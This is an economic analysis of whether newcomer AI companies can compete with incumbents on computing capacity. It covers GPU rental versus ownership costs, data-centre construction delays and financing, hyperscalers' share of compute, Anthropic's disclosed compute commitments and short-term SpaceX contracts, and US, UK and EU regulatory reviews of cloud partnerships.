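They save first by not paying a cloud provider's profit. In early September 2026, the lowest rent for a GB300 on GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which compares offers from more than 35 providers, was $4.31 an hour. That is 87 per cent more than the $2.31 that SemiAnalysis estimates it costs a large owner. In the example, serving 500 million chat users would cost the owner $0.9 billion a year and the renter $1.7 billion.

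Rents can also change quickly. On 28 November 2026 the closely related B300 chip was priced at $10.85 an hour on an index of implied rental prices, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that rate the renter's bill would be $4.4 billion. A large newcomer with a contract for several years presumably pays less than this, but it can't leave freely.

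An incumbent that designs its own chips can also avoid paying much of Nvidia's profit. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making its products, was 74.8 per cent in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Broadcom produces them. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third quarter of 2026, with the combined speed of 2 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

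Designing its own chips saves a company less than you would expect from Nvidia's margin, because chips are only part of the cost. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that servers account for 60 per cent of the total cost of owning a large AI data centre, and the rest goes on things like buildings, cooling and power. If a company's own chips halved the price of its servers, its total cost would fall by 30 per cent. Even if Nvidia's margin applied to every dollar spent on servers and the company avoided all of it, the total would fall by 45 per cent. No company could save that much, because it has to pay its own designers and Broadcom also makes a profit.

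It is also hard to tell how well such chips perform. Serving depends on memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed, so a chip that looks cheap from its specifications may be slow in practice. The tests that Quilici and colleagues published in August 2026 covered Nvidia and AMD chips but not yet Google's.

For chat, a newcomer can absorb these disadvantages. Renting costs $1.7 billion a year and owning costs $0.9 billion, a difference of about half the cost of a training run. For agents that use 100 times as many tokens, the difference is $81 billion a year. That is a barrier to entry even under Stigler's narrow definition, for as long as the newcomer has to rent.

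Good software can make up for some of this. SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek V4 ran very badly on AMD's chips when it first came out, and that AMD's engineers made it more than 100 times as fast within 26 days. The gain was that large only because the starting point was so poor, but it shows how much costs can differ between two companies with identical chips. Much of the best serving software is also open source. Engineers have used the *AgentX* tests to help them contribute more than 70 improvements to vLLM and similar projects, which newcomers can use for free.

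### Prices fall and bills rise

The price of a given quality of answer is falling very fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell by 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could get 75 per cent of a set of PhD-level science questions right for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question.

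The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium for a short time before rivals catch up. The falling price makes it harder for a newcomer to recover the sunk cost of training, because a company that spends a billion dollars to match last year's best model will have to sell it at a small fraction of last year's price.

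*The Price of Progress* (2025), a study from MIT, found a smaller fall in prices, of 5 to 10 times a year. In a reader comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be subsidising part of the fall. That may be true of some companies, but DeepSeek's prices were well above what its servers cost.

Du tried to separate the causes and found that cheaper chips explained almost none of the fall. Du attributed the rest to better software and model design, but that remainder also includes everything else the method cannot explain, such as thinner profit margins. The prices of the most expensive models showed almost no downward trend. Customers who want the best answers keep moving to the newest model, which is rarely cheap.

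Total bills rise because token use is growing faster than prices are falling. IMD (2026), a Swiss business school, gives the example of a unit of AI work whose price fell from a dollar to 10 cents in a year. If a job that took one unit now takes 50, the bill goes from one dollar to five. The number of tokens customers buy each week through OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, rose about 27-fold in a year, according to PyTorchKR's *a16z State of Markets II* (2026), a summary of a report by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Even if the price per token had fallen 13-fold over the same year, spending would have roughly doubled.

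Customers do not always foresee how much they will spend. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 of its engineers took up a coding agent. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, more slowly than OpenRouter's traffic. The comparison is loose because OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI traffic, but it helps to explain why rents for computing capacity have stayed high even as tokens have become cheaper, and why the computing bills of companies like Anthropic keep growing.

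The larger bills also affect which users a company can afford to serve for free. At the prices in the table, a chat user costs about 40 cents to $2.40 a year, which a little advertising could cover. A user whose agent needs 100 times the tokens costs about $44 to $240 a year.

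## Why can't every newcomer build its own data centres?

Renting the newest chips costs a newcomer almost twice what a large company spends to own them, so newcomers have good reason to build their own data centres, but hardly any have. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers, the companies with the largest fleets of data centres, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. They are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Google alone owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that came from its own TPU chips. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent of the total.

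Companies rarely say how many chips they own, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers. It uses Nvidia's revenue and estimated chip prices to work out how many chips Nvidia has sold. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each one's share, including about 21 per cent for Microsoft. Epoch AI checks these shares against the companies' capital spending and raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by 3 to 6 per cent because they get discounts. It adds the chips that Google and Amazon design to those companies' totals, and converts all chips to H100 equivalents by peak speed.

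The estimate leaves out Nvidia's unsold stock and counts chips that may be weeks or months away from running. Peak speed is also a better guide to training than to serving. Smuggling into China, which Epoch AI puts at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, probably makes little difference to the hyperscalers' share, because most of the smuggled chips seem to have passed through smaller companies. The estimate covers ownership, so when OpenAI or Anthropic rents chips, Epoch AI counts them under the company that owns them.

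The hyperscalers' share may not keep rising. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's sales grew faster among its other customers.

### From an empty site to a running data centre

To build a data centre, a company needs land near a strong power line and permits for construction and water. Permit times vary widely by location, and objections from neighbours can lengthen them. In the second quarter of 2025, local opposition blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion.

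The company also has to apply for a grid connection. The grid operator studies whether its network can carry the extra load and what new lines or substations that would require. By January 2026, large users in Texas had asked for more than 230 gigawatts, while the state's record demand was 85 gigawatts. Many of these projects will never go ahead, but a serious newcomer has to wait in the same queue. Many grid operators now ask for larger deposits and proof that a project is ready, which discourages speculators but also favours applicants with plenty of cash.

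Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own electricity from gas. They need 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre uses, to cover breakdowns and swings in demand, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency found that only about a fifth of such projects in the United States had started clearing land or building.

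Buyers also have to wait for chips. After a factory makes the silicon, another plant joins it to stacks of very fast memory in a single unit, a step called packaging. Packaging held back production in 2025, and then memory became the tighter limit. Memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. The world produces enough of the fast memory for about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year.

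Fitting the chips is quick by comparison. CoreWeave installed more than 50,000 of Nvidia's newest chips within weeks of getting access to a finished building. Epoch AI allows 150 days between a finished roof and a working data centre, which covers the interior, the racks and the network cabling.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Grid connection | 5 to 10 years in many places |
| New high-voltage line or substation | 4 to 6 years |
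| Transformers | 2 to 3 years |
| Gas turbines, for companies that generate their own power | about 5 years |
| Construction | 2 to 3 years, or less than 2 for the fastest |
| Interior, racks and cabling | about 5 months |
| Memory for the chips | shortage until at least the end of 2027 |

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026 and summarised in *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026), projects that the world's data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, roughly double the 2025 figure. The 93 large AI sites now under construction will need about 50 gigawatts, as much as Great Britain uses at its peak. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, November 2026) reports that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland need far more power than the local grids can supply, and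 that shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment also limit growth.

An incumbent that wants a new site also has to wait, so the queue is not a barrier to entry by Stigler's definition. But the incumbent can keep selling from its existing data centres while it waits, whereas the newcomer has nothing to sell. The delay is therefore closer to an antitrust barrier in McAfee and Mialon's sense.

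### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI puts the typical cost of an AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion, and the rest goes on the building, power and cooling equipment, labour and land. The brokerage Bernstein estimates about $35 billion, while Nvidia has said $50 billion to $60 billion. Bernstein thinks Nvidia was allowing for more expensive future chips, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025).

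In Epoch AI's model, a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs a hyperscaler about $8.5 billion a year to own and run. That rises to about $13 billion if the computing hardware lasts only three years, and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Electricity accounts for about $0.6 billion of the annual cost and servers for about $5 billion, so a company that has bought its servers and then waits a year for a grid connection loses far more than it could save by finding cheap power. This explains why some developers accept the expense of generating their own.

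A newcomer can start with much less than a gigawatt. DeepSeek's 278 servers would draw about 3 megawatts, based on the power use of CoreWeave's H100s, and a data centre of that size would cost around $150 million. The 5,800 servers that could answer 500 million chat users would need about 70 megawatts and $3 billion. If those users had agents that used 100 times as many tokens, serving them would take about 7 gigawatts and $300 billion. A well-funded start-up could build enough for chat, but building enough for agents on that scale would cost more than any single company plans to spend on capital projects in 2026.

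Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Google's parent Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). Some of this has nothing to do with AI, and Amazon's figure includes warehouses. Even so, Meta's budget, the smallest of the four, would pay for about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows the hyperscalers' total rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027.

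### Profits and loans

The incumbents have paid for most of their data centres out of the profits of their older businesses. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon's operations brought in $148.5 billion in the year to March 2026, about three times the total lent for Anthropic's building programme. A company spending its own cash doesn't have to convince a lender that people will use its assistant.

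This advantage is shrinking, because the hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing by about 70 per cent a year and their operating cash flow by only 23 per cent. Epoch AI projected that spending would overtake cash flow in about the third quarter of 2026 for the five combined, in early 2027 for Alphabet and later that year for Meta. But Alphabet and Meta were already spending more than they took in by late October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). Alphabet had by then raised $85 billion by selling shares, The Decoder reported.

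So the incumbents now need outside money too, but they can get it on the strength of their other businesses. Epoch AI's study of Anthropic describes what a newcomer has to arrange. Anthropic will lease more than a gigawatt of TPUs for five years from a company that exists only to buy them. Investors have promised to lend that company $34.5 billion. Broadcom, which produces the TPUs for Google, will cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the lenders Broadcom protects accept 5.75 per cent interest, while those without protection get 8.5 per cent.

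Part of the difference in interest rates exists because the unprotected lenders are repaid last. Even if Broadcom's promise accounted for all of it, the extra cost would be small. On $30 billion of hardware paid off over five years, the higher rate adds about $540 million a year, or 6 per cent of the annual cost of owning and running a gigawatt.

Getting the loans is harder. Five property developers have borrowed another $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of data centres for Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the rent if the intermediary, Fluidstack, fails to pay. Three of the developers, TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, began as bitcoin miners and already controlled sites with large power connections, so Anthropic avoided much of the wait for a grid connection.

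Anthropic was also an unusual borrower, with nearly $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the programme in November 2025 and more than $47 billion by May 2026. Broadcom and Google helped because they profit when Anthropic uses more TPUs. A start-up without revenue or a supplier willing to share the risk would find it much harder to borrow on this scale.

### Can incumbents keep rivals out by building early?

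In 1977 the economist Michael Spence argued that an incumbent could deter rivals by building more capacity than it needs. It leaves some of the capacity idle and charges a high price, but if a rival enters, the incumbent uses all of its capacity and the extra supply pushes the price below the rival's costs.

Avinash Dixit pointed out in 1980 that a rival need not believe an incumbent's threat to flood the market, because doing so would hurt the incumbent too. A sensible rival considers what the incumbent would want to do after entry. Building early still matters, because an incumbent that has already paid for its capacity considers only running costs when deciding how much to sell.

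Suppose the price of a unit of computing is $100 minus one dollar for every unit on sale. Each unit costs $30 to build and $10 to run, and a newcomer must also sink $150 into developing a model. If neither the newcomer nor its one rival has built anything yet, each will build and sell 20 units, and the price will be $60. The newcomer makes $20 on each unit, or $400 in all, which leaves $250 after paying for its model.

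Suppose the incumbent has already built 40 units. It would still run all of them if a newcomer arrived, because each costs only another $10 to run. The newcomer's best option would then be to sell 10 units at $50 each, which would earn it $100 before the cost of the model. After paying for the model it would lose $50, so it stays out. The incumbent sells all 40 units at $60 each and keeps a profit of $800.

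This argument holds only if incumbents have enough capacity to bring the price down, and in 2026 they don't. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages in the spring because the company could not get servers fast enough. During a shortage, a new data centre can sell its capacity at a price that covers its full cost without taking customers from anyone. The hyperscalers also rent chips to newcomers, which makes little sense if they want to keep newcomers out.

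Building early also gives a company an advantage in a shortage, because ordering memory, transformers and grid connections first leaves less for everyone else. Companies other than the incumbents can do this too. Matsuoka cites reports that OpenAI's Stargate building programme has taken up to 40 per cent of the world's output of DRAM, the standard kind of memory chip.

Dixit's mechanism could become important if the shortage ends. Matsuoka estimates that companies' announced plans would increase capacity about 2.6-fold by 2029, and that token use would have to double every year for four years for the new data centres to cover their costs. If token use grows more slowly, incumbents with paid-off chips could afford to undercut newcomers. Matsuoka gives a 25 per cent chance to a crash scenario of roughly this kind. Anyone lending to a newcomer today has to allow for that risk, so the prospect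 of a glut may already make entry harder.

### How xAI built Colossus

xAI, now SpaceXAI, is the main exception among the newcomers. Before SpaceX took it over in early 2026, it was the only large company devoted purely to AI that owned most of its compute. Its first big data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, opened in August 2024. Nvidia said that the two companies had installed 100,000 chips there in 122 days, and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

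xAI got through the early steps so quickly by avoiding some of them. It used an empty factory, so it did not have to wait for a building. When the local grid could not supply enough power, it brought in gas turbines on trailers. Environmental groups objected that it was running them without the necessary permits.

Quartz (2026) expected five data centres to reach a gigawatt in 2026. xAI's second site, Colossus 2, was on course to do so 12 months after construction began, the fastest of the five. By November 2026 it was the largest AI data centre in the world, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The size of the largest single site has doubled about every seven months since Colossus 1 opened.

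xAI built its data centres quickly but still had much less compute than the incumbents. At the end of 2025, its two main sites had the combined computing power of about 550,000 H100s, between a seventh and a quarter of the Nvidia compute that each of the four largest hyperscalers owned.

It was also expensive. At Epoch AI's figure for typical costs, the 300 megawatts of Colossus 1 would cost about $13 billion, and a gigawatt at Colossus 2 would cost $44 billion. Reusing a factory probably made Colossus 1 somewhat cheaper. xAI raised $6 billion from investors in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December, and outside investors own part of Colossus 2. Few founders could raise so much for a company that had only just released its first assistant. Owning the data centres also didn't guarantee enough users to fill them, since SpaceX now rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

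### Public computing programmes

Governments offer some help to developers who can't build their own data centres. By October 2025 the European Union had chosen 19 "AI factories", supercomputing centres that give start-ups and researchers time on their machines. The most powerful of these machines, JUPITER in Jülich, Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 H100-generation Nvidia chips. These provide about half a per cent as much compute as Google had at the end of that year, and AI developers share JUPITER with climate scientists and physicists.

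The European Commission has also proposed up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. At OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, 100,000 chips provide about as much compute as 250,000 H100s. If the gigafactories used equally powerful chips, all five together would have a quarter of the compute that Google already owned at the end of 2025.

The American programme is smaller. In January 2024, the National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and teachers access to computers that federal agencies and companies contribute. The task force that designed the full version estimated that it would cost $2.6 billion over six years, which is less than five days of Amazon's capital budget for 2026.

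These programmes can still help a small company train a modest model or adapt an open-weight one. Once millions of people want to use its product, the company will have to find servers elsewhere.

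## Can a newcomer rent the capacity from its rivals?

OpenAI has grown almost entirely on other companies' servers. The data centres it rented could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) equates these figures to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100 chips. OpenAI's compute grew faster than its power use because each new generation of chips does more work per watt.

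OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. If its capacity rose steadily over the year, it averaged 1.25 gigawatts and cost about $12.8 billion per gigawatt. That is about 50% more than the $8.5 billion a year that a hyperscaler pays to own and run a gigawatt in Epoch AI's model. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

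For most of this time, OpenAI depended on one supplier, Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in the company in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft also gained the right to sell OpenAI's models to its own customers, and built them into its own assistant, Copilot.

In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing capacity. It kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could rent new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up that right too. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft kept a stake of about 27 per cent in OpenAI. OpenAI has also signed contracts with Google and Amazon, and Amazon now offers OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers.

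By then OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users and wanted an enormous amount of capacity, so other suppliers were keen for its business. A start-up as small as OpenAI was in 2019 could hardly have asked for the same terms.

### How much the leading companies use

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The main uncertainty is how many chips were working. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, but a chip can take months to install. If the delay was three months, chips equal to 16 million H100s were running and OpenAI had 11 per cent of them. If it was six months, the total was 12 million and OpenAI had 14 per cent.

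OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute. Google and Meta own about a third of it, but each seems to use only about half of its share for its leading models. The five developers together therefore probably used less than half of the total. The rest ran smaller companies' models, open-weight models and systems such as those that choose posts and advertisements for social media feeds.

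### What Anthropic has promised to pay

The fullest public record of renting on this scale is Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. Anthropic published the first version on 26 October 2026 and amended it three times in November. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering closed on 20 November at $83 a share. The company raised $91.6 billion from the offering before fees, and $26.0 billion from a separate sale of shares to seven companies in its supply chain.

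Press reports of how much Anthropic has promised to spend on computing differ by more than $400 billion, mainly because they count different things. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) are based on the first version of the company's S-1 filing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) uses the first amendment, in which Anthropic filled in a total it had left blank. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026), which covers the amendment of 10 November, gives the latest total.

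| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Purchases of cloud computing | Kahn |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | $417 billion of deals that start in 2026 or 2027, plus $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031 | Forlini |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus leases of chips | Kahn |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, as of 2 November | Rijo |
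| $900.9 billion | The same measure as of 10 November | EconoTimes |

Even the larger totals omit some expected spending on compute. At the time of the first amendment, Anthropic expected to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion that it did not count as a commitment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

The schedule of payments matters more than the total, since some contracts run until 2045. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, which would not cover those payments.

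It expects to have paid $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, an average of $106 billion a year. In the third quarter it spent 58 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue. To keep that ratio, it would need average revenue of about $183 billion a year, 2.7 times the third-quarter rate, and more if it orders further capacity.

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sales brought in $117.6 billion. Together these would cover more than half of what it owes by 2030.

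Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it can't pay. He said Anthropic plans for a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible. Some of its contracts require it to pay for capacity it doesn't use, while most of its customers can leave at short notice.

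### The price of renting at short notice

In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing and infrastructure, or 48 cents per dollar of revenue. In the third quarter it spent $9.9 billion, or 58 cents. Revenue rose 47 per cent and computing costs 77 per cent, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's analysis of the first amendment. Anthropic attributed the higher share of revenue to $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term contracts, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year contracts.

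Anthropic did not say how much more it paid for short-term contracts, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. At 48 cents per dollar of revenue, it would have spent $8.2 billion, $1.7 billion less than it did. If the short-term contracts account for the whole difference, the same capacity would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, so Anthropic paid a premium of about 50 per cent.

Lower prices explain some of the rise. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced the quarter's revenue by about $600 million. Without them, computing would have cost 56 cents per dollar of revenue, and a premium of about 40 per cent would account for the rest of the rise. But Anthropic also said that it became more efficient during the quarter, which hides part of the premium, so the true premium may be higher than either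 estimate.

The extra capacity did little for Anthropic's profits in the short run. Between the second and third quarters, computing costs rose by $4.3 billion and revenue by $5.4 billion, or 80 cents of added computing costs for each added dollar of revenue. Some of that computing went into research, which may pay off later. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It would have made a profit in the third quarter without a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' donations to charity.

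Anthropic would also have risked losing business if it had refused to pay the premium. Its customers had already run into usage limits and outages in the spring, and they could have taken their work to OpenAI or Google.

### A landlord who can leave

Anthropic does not name the supplier of its short-term capacity. In the same quarter, SpaceX earned $5.03 billion, or 34.5 per cent of its revenue, from a customer it calls Customer B. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Customer B is Anthropic, which has overtaken the US government as SpaceX's largest customer. Cape Fear Advisors notes that the two amounts match closely, but neither company has confirmed a connection.

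Anthropic and SpaceX signed their first contracts in May 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Either side could end the arrangement on 90 days' notice. Anthropic got all of Colossus 1, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2.

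Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic paid a large premium for its Colossus capacity. If Colossus 2 supplied as much compute as Colossus 1, Anthropic paid $25,000 a year per H100-equivalent. If Colossus 2 supplied very little, the price was closer to $50,000. OpenAI paid roughly $15,000 in 2025, based on its $16 billion in spending divided by the average of its capacity at the start and end of the year.

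By October the contracts had grown to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and up to $120.5 billion through 2029. The companies also postponed the earliest exit, which under the terms SpaceX filed in June would have let either side leave by early November 2026 (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). Under the new terms, notice is possible from January 2027 on one agreement and from March on the other, so the capacity could be lost by early April and the end of May respectively.

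Once SpaceX was delivering all the capacity, Anthropic would pay it about $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as Anthropic spent on all its computing in the third quarter. If SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic would have 90 days to replace capacity that takes years to build.

Elon Musk has said that SpaceX, rather than Anthropic, asked for the short term. The option is useful to SpaceX, which told investors in its prospectus that it could use its computing resources for its own AI products, including the next version of Grok (quoted in Willison, 2026). But SpaceX would lose a third of its revenue if Anthropic left, so it has a strong reason to continue.

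After the initial period, Anthropic's exposure to SpaceX is about three months' rent, compared with years of rent under a multi-year contract. The clause that limits this exposure also lets SpaceX leave just as easily, so Anthropic has a lower sunk cost but a less secure supply.

Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop the SpaceX contracts first, because they are its most expensive and Anthropic has said it wants to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity. Whether it can do so depends on when the cheaper capacity arrives.

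### Capacity that depends on someone else's loan

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in the first amendment, or 24 per cent, was uncertain because either a party could still terminate the arrangement or the supplier first had to obtain financing, a site or a permit. Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion of this by the end of September 2027, so SpaceX can withdraw its capacity months before most of the uncertain capacity is due.

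Some of the capacity for rent comes from neoclouds, younger companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. A neocloud often has too little cash to buy the chips a large customer wants, so it signs the customer first, then borrows from lenders who expect to be repaid from the customer's rent. If the lenders refuse, the customer gets no chips, though it owes nothing.

If Lambda, an American neocloud, fails to secure the lease on a data centre, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to it ends. Nscale, a British neocloud, has promised only its "best efforts" to find financing. Anthropic's deal with the chip maker AMD also depends partly on financing. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers' capacity could arrive late, cost more or never arrive if lenders withdrew.

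Musk wrote in October 2026 that debt markets had almost closed to companies whose revenue all comes from AI data centres, and he predicted that many of the world's 200 or more neoclouds would fail or merge. He has a stake in this forecast because he competes with them for customers. If he is right, a small newcomer would suffer more than Anthropic. It would lose the suppliers that have least reason to favour an assistant of their own, and it has no revenue to reassure its supplier's bank.

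### Leasing a building before choosing the chips

Anthropic has responded to the high price of short-term capacity with a programme called Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power, then build and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the capacity. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five-year leases, excluding interest. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that one landlord, the former bitcoin miner TeraWulf, has leased out about 401 megawatts in Kentucky for 20 years and will deliver it in 2027 and 2028.

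Anthropic secures buildings early and orders chips later, when it has a better idea of what it needs. This makes sense because a site remains useful for decades, while chips soon lose value. Waiting to order chips means committing less money to a guess about demand, though in a shortage it may also mean a longer wait for delivery.

The programme is meant to make Anthropic less dependent on its competitors, but two of them are helping to finance it. Broadcom could provide up to $42 billion, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion. Unlike a cloud customer, Anthropic would control what runs in the buildings, but it would still owe money to Google and Amazon, which have assistants of their own.

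### Suppliers that are also rivals

Kahn reports that at least $389.9 billion of Anthropic's $475 billion in cloud purchases will go to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business. All four offer an assistant that competes with Claude. Anthropic told investors that its cloud suppliers might serve their own products first when capacity is short, and could learn how its business works from its computing needs.

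A supplier that cut Anthropic off would lose its rent but could use the chips to serve the customers Anthropic lost. At third-quarter figures, it would lose 58 cents of rent for each dollar of sales Anthropic lost. If it could serve those customers at the same prices with the same chips, it would profit only by winning more than 58 per cent of the lost sales. Many of those customers would go to OpenAI or another rival, so cutting Anthropic off entirely looks unprofitable.

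If the supplier could disrupt just the computing that answers Anthropic's customers, it would need to win only 15 per cent of the lost sales, because that computing cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or 15 cents for each dollar of revenue. In practice, Anthropic could move chips from research to serving customers, so the loss would fall mainly on its next model. A supplier that wanted to hurt Anthropic might do better to delay deliveries than to refuse them, because a deliberate delay is hard to distinguish from an ordinary shortage.

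Anthropic has protected itself by using several suppliers and four kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and processors from Nvidia and AMD. Its own software decides which work runs where. Anthropic says this took years of significant investment, so a later newcomer would have to spend a lot to bargain as freely. Anthropic still depends heavily on single sites. At the end of 2025, Amazon's campus in Indiana held Trainium chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, roughly two fifths of Anthropic's compute.

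Many of the suppliers are also investors. The buyers in the $26.0 billion private share sale were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, the memory maker Micron and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Their investment equals more than a third of what Anthropic owes in the coming year, much of it to the same companies. The shares carry almost no votes, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so the suppliers' influence comes mainly from their contracts.

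Owning shares gives a supplier a reason to treat Anthropic well, since cutting it off would reduce the value of those shares. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also buy Anthropic's models. A newcomer without such ties could offer only rent, and a supplier with limited capacity could prefer a customer in which it has invested.

### What the regulators found

In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained shares in the developers or in their revenue, and in some cases rights to be consulted, to exert some control or to exclude other suppliers. The developers also had to spend much of each investment on the investor's own cloud.

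The staff warned that these terms could make it harder for other developers to get computing capacity and engineers, and harder for the partners to change supplier. They also worried about the sensitive information the cloud companies received. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who became chairman days later, dissented from the part of the study about possible harm to competition.

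Some of the terms have since loosened, including those in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. But developers now have to spend far more with their partners, which makes leaving far more expensive.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed the same three partnerships under merger law and decided that none fell within its powers. Its separate inquiry into cloud computing, completed in July 2025, found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of British customers' spending, and that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched provider in a year. The inquiry blamed the fees that providers charge for moving data out, technical differences between clouds, and Microsoft's licences, which can make its software more expensive to run on rivals' clouds. It recommended that the authority consider early in 2026 whether to use its new powers over large digital companies against Amazon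 and Microsoft.

Under the European Union's Data Act, which took effect in September 2025, cloud providers may charge no more than their costs when a customer switches, and from January 2027 they may charge nothing. Google responded by dropping its data fees for customers in the EU and the UK who use several clouds at once.

Fees for moving data out of a cloud barely matter to an AI developer. At 9 cents a gigabyte, a common list price, moving a 750-gigabyte model to another cloud would cost about $68. Rewriting software for a different chip costs much more, and a multi-year commitment to pay for capacity costs more still. The British and European measures do little to reduce either of these larger costs.

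### Do the highest earners take everything?

Rents for AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. A company can afford to pay as much for a chip as it earns from it, so while chips are scarce, the companies that earn the most from them should outbid everyone else. The success of the first newcomers would then shut out later ones.

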